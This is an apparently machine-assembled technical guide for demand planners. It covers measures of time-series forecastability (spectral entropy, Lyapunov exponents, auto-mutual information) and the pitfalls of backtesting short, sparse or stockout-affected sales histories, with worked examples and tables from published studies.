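Any sales history is the sum of its average and a set of regular waves. The longest wave spans the whole history, and the shortest repeats every two periods. The Fourier transform calculates how much of the variance comes from each wave. For a strongly seasonal product, most of the variance comes from the yearly wave and a few shorter ones. In a long series of independent noise, all waves contribute roughly equally.

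Spectral entropy measures how evenly the variance is spread. The planner removes the average and any trend, calculates the share $p_i$ of the variance at each of $N$ frequencies, and then works out the entropy $H$ and the score $\Omega$:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \Omega = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln N}$$

Suppose four frequencies have shares of the variance of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230 = 0.940. The highest possible entropy for four frequencies is ln 4 = 1.386, which occurs when every share is 0.25, so the score is 1 − 0.940/1.386 = 0.32. The score would be 0 if the shares were equal and 1 if one frequency had all the variance.

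The product that repeats sales of 10, 20, 30 and 20 units follows a single four-month wave, so its score is 1. Over a long history, the same figures in random order have a nearly flat spectrum and a score near 0, although both products have the same coefficient of variation.

### A formula to check before copying

The measure comes from Goerg's *Forecastable Component Analysis (ForeCA)* (2012). *Time Series Forecastability Measures* (Wang, Klee and Roos, 2025) applies it to M5, but the printed formula leaves out the minus sign in Goerg's entropy and divides by ln 2π instead of ln N.

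With the missing sign, the four-frequency example scores 1.51 and a flat spectrum scores 1.75, so noise looks more forecastable than a pattern. Restoring the sign changes these scores to 0.49 and 0.25, but that isn't enough, because a flat spectrum over 100 frequencies then scores −1.51.

The 2π belongs to Goerg's definition for a continuous spectrum, whose frequencies run from −π to π. For a finite list of frequencies, Goerg divides by the logarithm of the number of frequencies. The formula that Wang and colleagues print can't give a value below 1, but the M5 scores they report are all below 0.4, so their program must have used a different formula. A planner who copies the printed formula would rank products in the wrong order.

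### Why the score is not an error limit

Goerg points out that the spectrum captures all the dependence in a series only if the series is Gaussian, meaning that its values are jointly normally distributed. For example, the equation $y_{t+1} = 4y_t(1-y_t)$ produces a non-Gaussian series of irregular values between 0 and 1 that are uncorrelated with one another. The spectrum is therefore flat and the score is 0, even though each value exactly determines the next.

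Even for Gaussian series, the score doesn't rank products by their lowest achievable error. That error depends on the entropy rate, which is the uncertainty about the next value that remains once the whole past is known. Goerg stresses that spectral entropy is a different quantity. For a Gaussian series with a long history, the lowest mean squared error one period ahead, as a fraction of the variance, is the geometric mean of the spectral shares divided by their ordinary mean. The table assumes that the shares belong to four equally wide frequency bands.

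| Shares of the variance | Spectral score | Lowest mean squared error, as a share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 | 65% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.01 | 0.18 | 55% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 100% |

The second series has the lower score but can be forecast more accurately. Its almost empty band is useful because it rules out a whole class of movements.

### Permutation and sample entropy

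Permutation entropy groups short stretches of a series by the order of their values, and three successive values can come in six orders. The eight-period series used earlier (12, 15, 11, 14, 18, 13, 16, 12) has six overlapping stretches of three. Three have the highest value in the middle and the lowest at the end, two have the highest value first and the lowest in the middle, and one rises throughout. The entropy of these shares (1/2, 1/3 and 1/6) is 1.01, or 56% of the maximum, ln 6. A lower percentage means a more regular series, but with only six stretches, even random sales would usually fall well below 100%. The measure also needs a rule for ties, which are common when a product often has no sales.

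Sample entropy measures how often stretches of a series that match closely still match one step later. If 100 pairs of two-month stretches match closely, and 60 of them also match in the third month, the sample entropy is −ln 0.6 = 0.51. Lower values are supposed to mean a more regular series.

Sample entropy is misleadingly low for series with many zeros. Suppose a part sells one unit in 10% of months, at random, and none in the rest. Any two months match 82% of the time, mostly because both are zero, so the sample entropy is about 0.20. Normally distributed noise has a sample entropy of about 2.2 at the usual tolerance of a fifth of a standard deviation. Neither series contains any pattern, but the lower entropy makes the part's sales look far more regular.

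### The largest Lyapunov exponent

The largest Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two similar situations drift apart. Wang and colleagues describe each date by $m$ sales figures, such as those of three successive months, and find the other date whose figures are most similar. They then compare the distance between the two at the start, $\delta_0$, with the distance $\Delta t$ periods later:

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\Delta t}\ln\frac{\delta(\Delta t)}{\delta_0}$$

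Averaging over many pairs gives the estimate. If a distance of 1 unit grows to 4 units in two periods, $\lambda$ is (ln 4)/2 = 0.69. This is also the true exponent of the equation $y_{t+1} = 4y_t(1-y_t)$, in which small errors double each period on average. An error of 0.001 in the starting value therefore hardly affects the next forecast but makes the forecast ten periods ahead useless. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the general effect of chaos, which allows short-term forecasts but not long-term ones.

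Random sales also produce a positive estimate of the exponent, because two similar months in a random series are followed by unrelated sales, so the distance between them usually grows. Wang and colleagues added the exponent because spectral entropy can't separate chaos from noise, but they conclude from their own tests that neither measure can do so directly. A planner therefore can't tell from a high value whether a better short-term model might exist.

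### Auto-mutual information

Auto-mutual information measures the dependence between values $h$ periods apart:

$$I(Y_t;Y_{t+h}) = E\left[\ln\frac{p(Y_t,\,Y_{t+h})}{p(Y_t)\,p(Y_{t+h})}\right]$$

The numerator is the joint probability density of the two values, and the denominator is what that density would be if they were independent. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two values are independent, so unlike autocorrelation it detects curved relations such as the chaotic equation above. Unlike the entropy measures, it gives a separate figure for each horizon.

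In a Gaussian first-order autoregression, each period's deviation from the average is a fraction $\phi$ of the previous deviation plus new noise. The auto-mutual information at lag $h$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-\phi^{2h})$, and the lowest possible mean squared error for a forecast $h$ periods ahead is $1-\phi^{2h}$ times the series' variance. The table uses $\phi = 0.8$ and adds the naive forecast for comparison.

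| Horizon | Auto-mutual information | Lowest mean squared error | Naive forecast's mean squared error | Lowest error relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 nats | 36% of variance | 40% of variance | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.15 nats | 74% | 98% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.04 nats | 93% | 148% | 0.63 |

Auto-mutual information falls as the horizon grows, but the possible gain over the naive forecast rises. Auto-mutual information measures improvement over a forecast that ignores recent sales and always gives the long-run average, whereas the naive forecast repeats the last sales figure. One period ahead, that figure is already almost the best forecast. High auto-mutual information therefore shows that recent sales are informative, but not that a complicated model will beat a simple one.

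### A limit on every model

Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, uses mutual information to set a ceiling on what any model can gain. The argument applies to forecasts that give probabilities, scored by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. The expected log loss of any forecast has two parts:

$$\text{expected log loss} = H(Y_{t+h}\mid\mathcal{I}_t) + \text{approximation error}$$

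The first part is the uncertainty that remains given the information $\mathcal{I}_t$ the forecaster uses. The second is never negative and is zero only if the forecast gives the true probabilities. A forecaster who ignores the information can do no better than $H(Y_{t+h})$, so the most anyone can gain from it is $H(Y_{t+h})$ minus the first part. This difference is the mutual information between the future value and $\mathcal{I}_t$. Catt credits this identity to DelSole's earlier work on climate prediction and develops its consequences for forecasters.

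Suppose a part sells in half of all months, and each month has an 80% chance of matching the previous one, whether or not the part sold. Always forecasting a 50% chance of a sale gives a log loss of 0.693. The best possible forecast assigns 80% to a repeat and has a log loss of 0.500, which is also the entropy rate of this series. The most any model can gain over the 50% forecast is therefore 0.193 nats. A model that assigns 70% to a repeat has a log loss of 0.526, so it gains 0.167 nats, or 87% of the maximum. Catt calls this share the exploitation ratio.

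A more complex model can close the remaining 13% but can't exceed the ceiling, which only new information can raise. Summarizing the data can lower the ceiling, because replacing daily records with monthly totals never adds information about next month and may lose some.

The result is exact only for log loss. If past sales show that next month will be unusually volatile, but not whether sales will rise or fall, the mutual information is positive while the best single-number forecast is still the average. This information helps in setting safety stock but doesn't lower the RMSE. The planner also has to estimate the ceiling from data. Catt notes that this becomes harder as the forecaster uses more past values or other inputs, and may then take as much work as building the model.

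Most estimates therefore use only the latest value, which can badly understate how forecastable a seasonal product is. In Catt's example, a monthly series depends on both last month and the same month last year. The latest value alone provides 0.14 nats of information about sales one month ahead, 0.0004 six months ahead and 0.49 twelve months ahead. The six-month figure is too low because a planner who forecasts July sales in January already knows last July's sales, which provide the same 0.49 nats and reduce the lowest achievable mean squared error to about 38% of the variance.

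The same caution applies to the "informative horizon set" in *On the Limits of Prediction* (Catt, 2026), which lists the horizons where the information exceeds a chosen threshold. The paper's example is a seasonal monthly series with useful information at horizons 1 to 4 and 11 to 13 but not in between. For a product with a stable yearly pattern, a gap like that would probably mean that the planner left last year's sales out of the calculation.

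### What the M5 correlations compare

Wang and colleagues calculated both of their measures for M5 at four levels of aggregation. The table gives averages over the series at each level.

| Level | Spectral score, daily | Spectral score, weekly | Lyapunov exponent, daily | Lyapunov exponent, weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 0.374 | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.081 |
| Category | 0.358 | 0.341 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
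| Department | 0.339 | 0.333 | 0.051 | 0.169 |
| Product | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.833 | 0.231 |

They then forecast the series with exponential smoothing, a tree-based method and the pretrained model Chronos, and compared the scores with WAPE, the total absolute error divided by total sales. The correlations with WAPE were about 0.9 in absolute value, negative for the spectral scores and positive for the exponents.

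These correlations compare levels and subsets of M5, not individual products. Adding up products cancels much of their random variation, which makes the weekly pattern clearer and also lowers WAPE. The score and WAPE would therefore be correlated across levels even if the score did not distinguish between individual products.

Suppose four products have scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 and WAPEs of 70%, 80%, 70% and 80%. The correlation among them is zero, and they average a score of 0.25 and a WAPE of 75%. If departments average a score of 0.34 and a WAPE of 20%, categories 0.36 and 15%, and total sales 0.37 and 10%, the correlation across the four levels is −0.99. But planners already know that total sales are easier to forecast than a single product.

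In *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts*, Zhao and Ma (2025) forecast 28 days of sales for the 70 combinations of store and department in M5, all at one level of aggregation. Series with higher spectral scores had more accurate forecasts. But each series still combines a group of products, and the series differ greatly in volume, so the cancelling of random variation could explain part of this relation too. Neither study reports how well the score predicts errors among the 3,049 single products, where a planner would most like to use it.

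Wang and colleagues suggest treating a spectral score below 0.2 or an exponent above 1.0 as a sign of low forecastability. If the product scores, which have a spread of 0.08, are roughly normally distributed, about 28% of products fall below 0.2. Zhao and Ma compared each series with noise instead of using a fixed cut-off, and classed 84% of the same products as unforecastable. Both teams used the same data and basic measure, so a product's label depends heavily on the threshold.

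### A test on 47,992 monthly series

In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) tested auto-mutual information as a score for individual series, using the monthly series of the M4 competition. Catt estimated the score for each series at each horizon from 1 to 18 months, using only the training data. The forecasts came from automatically chosen exponential smoothing and from N-BEATS, a neural network trained on all the series together.

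| | Exponential smoothing | N-BEATS |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the score and accuracy | 0.112 | 0.126 |
| Same, using autocorrelation instead | 0.093 | 0.112 |
| Median MASE, lowest tenth of scores | 0.731 | 0.780 |
| Median MASE, highest tenth of scores | 0.516 | 0.490 |
| Difference between the two tenths | 29% | 37% |

The correlations look negligible and a difference of 29% to 37% looks useful, but both describe the same data correctly. Each correlation compares a score with the error in a single month, which is mostly luck, since even a poor forecast can happen to be exactly right. Taking the median of thousands of errors removes most of that luck.

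If errors are normally distributed and their typical size falls steadily with the score, a 29% fall from the lowest tenth of scores to the highest gives a rank correlation of only about 0.11 between the score and individual errors. A 37% fall gives about 0.14. These are close to the correlations Catt found, so those correlations are consistent with falls of this size.

The correlation is the better guide for a planner with two products, one from each end of the ranking. Under the same assumptions, the product with the high score would have the smaller scaled error in only 61% to 64% of months. The difference between the groups matters more to a business dividing its analysts' time between thousands of products.

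Auto-mutual information improved the correlation by only 0.014 to 0.019 over autocorrelation, which a spreadsheet can calculate. On artificial series, Catt found that auto-mutual information had no clear advantage where the dependence was linear and a larger advantage where it was curved (0.67 against 0.52). Most of the usable pattern in the M4 series is therefore probably linear.

The choice of error measure affects these results. For the seasonal naive forecast, the correlation was −0.10. Catt explains that MASE here divides by the seasonal naive error in the training data, which is small for strongly seasonal series and so inflates their scaled errors. Catt's theory paper cites much stronger rank correlations from a companion study, −0.41 to −0.72 between the score and a percentage error for five of six data frequencies. Much of the difference may come from steady series at a high level,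 which have small percentage errors and similar values from month to month.

Trends also raise the score. At a horizon of one month, the median score was 1.27 to 1.61 nats, depending on the field the series came from, such as industry or finance. For a Gaussian series, 1.27 nats would mean that the latest value explains 92% of the variance in the next month's value. Much of that variance is probably slow growth or decline, which the naive forecast also follows.

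### Comparing a series with noise

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the typical score for pure noise. That score is above zero in a finite sample because the spectrum of the noise is never perfectly flat. For normally distributed noise and an unsmoothed spectrum with $N$ frequencies (about half the number of periods), the expected entropy is $\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{3}+\dots+\tfrac{1}{N}$.

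| Length of series | Expected score of pure noise |
|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.14 |
| 100 periods | 0.11 |
| 277 weeks | 0.09 |
| 1,941 days | 0.06 |

The scores of 36-month noise series also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. A score of 0.18 could therefore easily be noise for a product with three years of monthly sales, but it would be strong evidence of a pattern in five years of daily sales.

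The table also casts doubt on Wang and colleagues' conclusion that adding up daily M5 product sales by week makes them significantly more forecastable. The average spectral score rises from 0.246 to 0.264, but shortening the series from 1,941 daily values to 277 weekly ones raises the expected score of pure noise by about 0.02, as much as the whole increase.

Zhao and Ma compared the forecastability score of each M5 series with the average score of noise series of the same length. All ten stores, all seven departments and 66 of the 70 store-department combinations scored better than this average, but only 496 of the 3,049 products (16%) did. The product result is odd because about half of all noise series should score better than their own average.

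Uneven sales may be the reason. A history with a single sale has a perfectly flat spectrum and scores 0, lower than normal noise. A few very large sales days have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing against noise with the same share of zeros as well as the same length.

Shuffling the product's own sales is easier and also preserves the sizes of the sales. The planner can do it in four steps:

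1. Calculate the score of the real history.
2. Put the same sales figures in random order and calculate the score again.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are 999 shuffled scores.
4. Count the shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one, add 1 and divide by 1,000.

A result below 0.05 means that random order would rarely produce such a high score. Among 1,000 products with no pattern, about 50 would still fall below 0.05, so a planner who tests many products needs a stricter threshold.

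Passing the test shows only that the sequence of sales matters. A product that sold about 20 units a month for two years and about 10 a month since then would pass easily, because shuffling destroys the drop. But the drop happened only once, so the history doesn't show when the next one will come. In a long daily series, a pattern too weak to affect any purchase order can also pass.

### Short and sparse histories

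Wang and colleagues found that spectral scores were stable with as few as 100 periods, which is less than four months of daily sales but more than eight years of monthly sales. For the Lyapunov exponent, they recommend at least 100 × $m$ periods. Describing each date by three months of sales ($m = 3$) would therefore require 25 years of monthly data. They warn against relying on either measure for monthly or yearly retail data.

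They also recommend using the exponent only if fewer than 70% of periods have no sales. When they replaced more than 80% of the values in artificial series with zeros, the exponent fell and wrongly indicated a stable system. In such a series, most months look identical to many others and are usually followed by more zeros, so the distances stay small. The spare-parts company's data, with 70% zeros, and the Royal Air Force data, with 90%, are both outside the range where the exponent is reliable.

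Auto-mutual information needs pairs of values $h$ periods apart, and Catt required at least 30 pairs, so a horizon of 18 months needs 48 months of history. On artificial series with 30 pairs, the average error of the estimate was 0.065 nats, against 0.027 nats for series of 240 months. The autoregression in the earlier table has auto-mutual information of 0.04 nats at a horizon of six, which is too small to distinguish from zero with a short history.

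Repeated values cause a further problem because Catt's estimation method assumes continuous data. Even in M4, 35.5% of series-horizon combinations contained an exactly repeated pair, and Catt added a tiny amount of random noise to separate the repeated values. If 70% of a part's months have no sales and months are independent, 49% of its pairs are two zeros. Catt lists intermittent series among the cases the study doesn't cover.

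### Prices, promotions and other outside information

A product may have a low forecastability score because the sales history doesn't include what drives its sales. Suppose a product sells 100 units in a normal week and 150 in a promotion week, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. If the retailer runs promotions in 20% of weeks at irregular intervals, sales have a variance of 500 and no pattern over time. The product would look like noise on both spectral entropy and auto-mutual information. A planner with the promotion calendar could reduce the mean squared error by 80%, to 100.

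In Catt's theory, the calendar is part of the information $\mathcal{I}_t$, and adding it can raise the ceiling on forecastability but not lower it. In one of Catt's examples, an outside indicator related to sales six to eight months later makes those three horizons forecastable. A low score from sales alone therefore doesn't show that sales can't be forecast, though a high score is evidence of a usable pattern.

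*Model-Agnostic Predictability Quantification of Multivariable Time Series* (Shu and Lampos, 2026) proposes a score that includes outside variables. The method cuts the history into windows, each containing the recent values of all the variables. For each window, it finds the most similar other windows, about eight if there are 400, and compares what the target did next. The score is close to 1 if similar windows usually lead to similar futures, and close to 0 if the futures have nothing in common.

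They tested the score on weather at 20 locations and on influenza rates, not on sales. For weather, the correlation between the score and a neural network's accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 across locations. Unlike the M5 correlations, these compare individual series at the same horizon. Adding measurements from neighboring places raised both the score and the accuracy, as expected.

A retailer would have to adapt the method. Its windows hold only past values, so next month's planned promotion is included only if the planner shifts the promotion column forward. The method also rescales each future stretch to the same average and spread, so it scores the shape of future sales but not their level, which is mainly what a planner needs to order stock.

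### Patterns that do not last

All these scores describe the period they are calculated from. Shu and Lampos also trained their neural network on one location's weather and tested it on another's. The score calculated on the training data had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.09). Calculating it on the training and test data together raised the correlation to 0.68, but a planner never has the test data in advance. Moving a model to a different place is a harsher change than most products go through in a year, though a new competitor or supplier could have a similar effect.

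Forecastability can also change within a single series. In *Beyond Model Ranking*, Feng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used energy, weather and similar data to measure how much of each future stretch a linear relation with the preceding history could explain. This share varied over time, and model errors rose sharply when it dropped. Calculating it requires the future values, so planners can't use it to screen products in advance. In a backtest, it could help them see whether a method failed at one origin because that period was unusually hard to forecast.

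Feng and colleagues also derive a "lower bound" on the mean squared error, but it holds only for a restricted class of linear forecasts. On electricity data with a horizon of 96 periods, the bound was 0.239, while the five models they tested had an average error of 0.166. A planner should therefore not treat the bound as the lowest achievable error.

A planner can backtest a forecastability score in the same way as a forecast. At each past origin, the planner calculates the score from the data available then, and divides the usual method's error over the following months by the naive forecast's error. If products with high scores don't have lower error ratios than products with low scores at the same level of aggregation, the score isn't useful for deciding which products deserve more work.

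## What goes wrong when the sales history is short or irregular?

A short history leaves few origins for a backtest and covers yearly events such as Christmas at most once. In an irregular history, some recorded sales don't reflect ordinary demand because the shelf was empty, the product wasn't for sale or a record is missing. Either problem can make the wrong method look best. The most helpful remedies are testing methods on older products, with their histories cut to the same length, and labelling every unusual period before scoring.

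### What 18 months of sales can show

Suppose a product went on sale in January, and the planner has 18 months of sales, up to June of the next year. With a first training set of 12 months, a horizon of three months and a step of one month, there are 18 − 12 − 3 + 1 = 4 origins. Their forecasts cover only January to June of the second year. If the planner also holds out the last three months, one origin is left.

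Starting at month 6 gives ten origins and includes December in the test. But no method has a December in its training data at that point, so the test measures only each method's error on the first December. Testing a seasonal forecast for December requires at least two Decembers, one for training and one for scoring.

Early origins are also unfair to methods with more parameters. The table compares forecasts from the historical average and from a straight-line trend when sales scatter independently around a fixed level. It gives each method's expected squared error one month ahead, as a multiple of the noise variance.

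| Months of training data | Average | Straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.17 | 1.87 |
| 12 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| 18 | 1.06 | 1.24 |

A backtest that starts at month 6 therefore exaggerates the disadvantage the trend line will have when the planner uses it with 18 months of data.

Scaled errors are unreliable too. For seasonal products, MASE often divides by the seasonal naive forecast's average error in the training data. That average can't be calculated with 12 months of data, uses one comparison with 13 months and uses six with all 18. If the year-to-year changes are independent and normally distributed, an average of six has a standard deviation of about 31% of its expected value. Ebrahim and colleagues measured this percentage as 33% with 24 months of data and 9% with 200 months for one of their seasonal processes.

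Two methods tested on the same product at the same origin have the same denominator, so it cancels in the ratio of their scaled errors. Unusually small denominators can still distort an average over many products.

| Question | Can 18 months answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does a method fail badly in ordinary months? | Usually |
| Is one of two similar methods slightly better? | No |
| Are the forecasts too high or too low on average? | Only if the bias is large |
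| How accurate will the December forecast be? | No |
| Was last December's peak due to Christmas or to one large order? | Not from the monthly totals alone |

Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that a flexible yearly pattern fitted to a single year may pick up temporary swings. They suggest checking whether a simpler weekly or calendar pattern performs just as well.

### Remedies and their costs

Starting the backtest at month 12 avoids the worst early fits but removes six of the ten origins. Limiting the comparison to simple methods, such as the naive forecast and short averages, makes the early fits more reliable. But these methods miss any seasonal pattern, which matters a great deal for a product like sun cream.

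Pooling errors over similar products gives more data. Fifty products with four origins each give 200 errors at every horizon, but these errors all come from the same few months, and a warm April affects sales of every cold drink. If the errors of any two products have a correlation of 0.2, averaging over 50 products is only as informative as averaging over about 4.6 independent ones. Pooling also finds the best method for the group, which may not be the best for each product.

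If the model is purely autoregressive, ordinary cross-validation can test it on more of a short history than rolling-origin evaluation can. With a model that uses the previous two months, cross-validation tests 16 of the 18 months, while a rolling-origin test that starts at month 12 with a horizon of one tests six. But cross-validation requires a stable series and uncorrelated errors, and both are hard to check with a short history. With 16 errors, the standard error of their correlation is about 0.25, so the planner could easily miss a correlation of 0.3.

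The planner can also test forecasts on older products. For each similar product with a long record, the planner uses only the first 18 months of sales after launch to forecast the following December, then compares the forecast with actual sales. This tests forecasting under the new product's conditions, including its early growth. It works only if the older products resemble the new one, and a company entering a new market may have none that do.

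### How the length of the series changes the ranking

Ebrahim and colleagues tested TimesFM-3 on simulated data, including two seasonal processes with a 12-month cycle. A seasonal ARIMA model generated the first. With 24 months of data, automatic ARIMA had a MASE of 2.28, compared with 1.32 for TimesFM-3, but with 48 months or more, automatic ARIMA's error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. An exponential smoothing model generated the second, but with 24 months of data, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.15 for TimesFM-3 and 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast.

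The classical methods came from suitable model families but had too little data. With two years of data, automatic ARIMA never selected a seasonal model, and automatic exponential smoothing selected one for 8.5% of the first set of series and none of the second. The seasonal naive forecast did well because it assumes only that the season lasts 12 months.

The researchers also cut 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition to their most recent 24, 48 or 96 months and forecast the next 18. The table gives the MASE, scaled using the full history in every column.

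| Method | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

TimesFM-3 leads the classical average by about 5% when given 24 months of history and has no clear lead when given more. The researchers didn't test whether the 5% was due to chance, and they couldn't rule out that TimesFM-3 had trained on these series. Every series had at least 120 months of data before they shortened it, so the results come from mature series and may not apply to a product in its second year, which may still be growing towards its normal level.

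Retail results are less consistent. Iyer and Dabbeeru trained LightGBM and their world model on different lengths of history. On M5, LightGBM's error fell by 17% when the history increased from one year to two, and by another 4% when it increased from two years to four. On Favorita, LightGBM's error barely changed between one year and four.

### Failed fits and substituted forecasts

Some models can't forecast sales of a product with a short history. If the program drops those products from a model's score, the score covers only products with long histories, which are often easier to forecast.

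Suppose a planner has 100 products, 40 of them with short histories. Method A has an average scaled error of 0.80 on the long histories and 1.20 on the short ones. Method B has an error of 0.85 on the long histories and fails on the short ones, where the naive forecast has an error of 1.30.

| How the planner treats the failures | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them from B's score only | 0.96 | 0.85 |
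| Score both methods on the 60 long histories | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Replace them with the naive forecast | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Method B looks better only in the first row, where the two scores cover different products. The second row is the fair comparison of the models. The third row is useful if the business would use the naive forecast for the other 40 products, but its score is for a combination of two methods, and the planner should label it that way.

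Chin and colleagues propose that published comparisons should log and count every failure, and never silently replace one with a simpler forecast. They left six of their seven neural sequence models unranked on the Royal Air Force's spare parts because five had scores for only some of the parts and one had an unstable run.

Forecasting software can also produce forecasts after a model fit has failed. Ebrahim and colleagues fitted one version of ARIMA, with the correct model form for their seasonal process, to 24 months of data. The fitting procedure failed to settle on parameter values for 156 of 200 series, but the program still produced forecasts for them. They reported the failures and drew no conclusions from that case.

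### Results for new and unfamiliar items

Iyer and Dabbeeru calculated a separate score for the series whose first sale came less than 26 weeks before the forecast. The table shows the M5 error measure for each of their two models and for the average of the two forecasts.

| Data set | World model | LightGBM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analgesics | 1.291 | 1.459 | 1.350 |
| Bottled juice | 1.303 | 1.393 | 1.312 |
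| Cheese | 1.222 | 1.411 | 1.284 |
| Frozen entrees | 1.473 | 1.471 | 1.336 |
| Soft drinks | 1.379 | 1.397 | 1.334 |
| Snack crackers | 4.204 | 4.565 | 4.328 |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 2.703 | 2.642 | 2.608 |
| M5 | 0.866 | 1.024 | 0.907 |
| Favorita | 0.539 | 0.667 | 0.525 |

The world model had a lower error than LightGBM on seven of the nine data sets. In a series-by-series comparison, it was clearly more accurate on six data sets and clearly less accurate on one.

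The rows aren't comparable. The measure divides by the changes in an item's sales since its first sale, and an item with five weeks of sales has only four changes. A few small denominators may explain much of the 4.2 for snack crackers.

The advantage on new items also made little difference overall. Using the world model for short histories and the average for everything else did no better than the average alone on eight data sets, and did worse on snack crackers. Short histories made up less than 2% of the series in M5, Favorita and Breakfast at the Frat, so an overall score on those data sets barely reflects how well a method forecasts new products.

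In a second test, the researchers kept a fifth of the items out of training. The models then forecast those items from their recent sales.

| Data set | World model | LightGBM | LightGBM without item labels | LightGBM's forecasts as a share of actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.678 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 93% |
| Snack crackers | 0.626 | 0.753 | 0.663 | 68% |
| Breakfast at the Frat | 0.546 | 0.843 | 0.603 | 66% |
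| M5 | 0.862 | 0.918 | 0.851 | 84% |
| Favorita | 0.709 | 0.899 | 0.797 | 77% |

LightGBM normally uses a label that identifies each item, and it forecast far too little for items whose labels were missing from the training data. Removing the labels fixed most of this error on four of the five data sets, but it also made LightGBM less accurate on the items it had trained on, by 10% for snack crackers. A retailer using LightGBM may therefore want one model with labels for established items and another without them for new items.

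This test is about unfamiliar items rather than short histories, because many of the held-out items had been on sale for years. Iyer and Dabbeeru didn't test products with no sales.

### Choosing a treatment for irregular periods

Masking a period means leaving it out of the calculation while keeping its place in the calendar. The table gives a reasonable default for each kind of irregularity.

| Irregularity | In the training data | In the test data |
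|---|---|---|
| Stockout | Mask, or correct with an estimate | Report separately, and don't treat sales as demand |
| Before launch | Leave out | Leave out |
| After withdrawal | Leave out | Keep, unless the planner knew the date at the origin |
| Missing record | Mask, or fill in and flag | Mask |
| Return | Keep in a separate column | Score either gross or net sales throughout |
| Moving holiday | Keep, with a calendar column | Keep |
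| Promotion | Keep, with the promotion plan | Keep, and split the results |
| Sudden break | Mask or shorten the window once the business knows of it | Keep, and split the results |

### Stockouts

Suppose a shop stocks 9 loaves a day, and customers want 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 on five successive days. Demand averages 10, but the shop records sales of 6, 8, 9, 9 and 9, which average 8.2.

| Daily forecast | MAE against demand | MAE against recorded sales | MAE on the two days with bread left |
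|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 3.00 |
| 8.2 | 2.76 | 0.96 | 1.20 |

The forecast of 10 is better, but a backtest on recorded sales ranks 8.2 above it. If the shop then stocks 8 loaves a day, sales to the same customers will average 7.6, and the next forecast may be lower still. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this cycle in fresh-food retailing.

Masking the sold-out days doesn't help here because they were the days with the highest demand. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) explains that recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock, so demand above the stock level goes unrecorded. Masking is safe when the stockout had nothing to do with demand, such as when a delivery was late.

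Sales on a sold-out day still give a minimum for that day's demand. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026) treats sales of four as demand of exactly four if stock remained, and as demand of at least four if it didn't. In the bread example, demand was at least 9 on three days out of five. Median demand was therefore at least 9, so the planner can reject 8.2 as an estimate of the median without guessing how many sales the shop lost.

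Long stockouts do more damage. *Approximate Bayesian Inference in Linear State Space Models for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2017) shows an item whose forecast fell to zero because the model treated out-of-stock days as days without demand. Treating those days as missing data kept the forecast from falling to zero, though it became less certain during the gap.

The M5 and Favorita datasets don't mark stockouts. FreshRetailNet-50K marks them hourly in 50,000 series, which cover 863 perishable products in 898 stores across 18 Chinese cities. Stores usually restocked at 6 a.m., which brought the share of products out of stock below 2%, but by 8 p.m. it had reached 26%. With hourly records, a planner can still use the morning's sales from a day when a product sold out in the afternoon.

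Wang, Gu and colleagues used TimesNet, a neural network, to estimate demand during stockouts, then trained a second network to forecast the next seven days. The table gives the WAPE, followed in brackets by the bias as a share of sales.

| Training data | All products | Slow sellers | Fast sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded sales | 31.8% (−7.4%) | 37.0% (−1.7%) | 28.0% (−11.5%) |
| Sales corrected for stockouts | 29.0% (+2.6%) | 37.3% (+7.8%) | 23.0% (+0.9%) |

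The correction greatly improved forecasts for fast sellers but made forecasts for slow sellers too high. The evaluation covered only periods without stockouts, so the results don't show how accurate the forecasts were when demand exceeded stock. The data also cover only about three months, from March to June 2024, which is too short to test a yearly pattern.

The choice of correction also matters. In one test, several programs estimated sales that had been hidden from hours when products were in stock. In total, TimesNet's estimates were 1.4% too high, while SAITS's were 60% too low.

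When a data set has no stock records, researchers sometimes infer stockouts from the sales. *InvEvolve* (2026) flags a day as a stockout if sales were zero or unusually low compared with recent levels. This may be acceptable for preparing training data, but excluding flagged days from the test data would also remove days when the forecast was too high.

Stockouts also affect sales of other products. When one brand of milk runs out, some customers buy another, so the second brand's sales overstate its usual demand. *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution* (2026) deals with the case where the retailer doesn't know when each product sold out, and therefore what later customers could choose from. A planner can check for this switching by also scoring forecasts of the category's total sales, where it largely cancels out.

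### Launches and withdrawals

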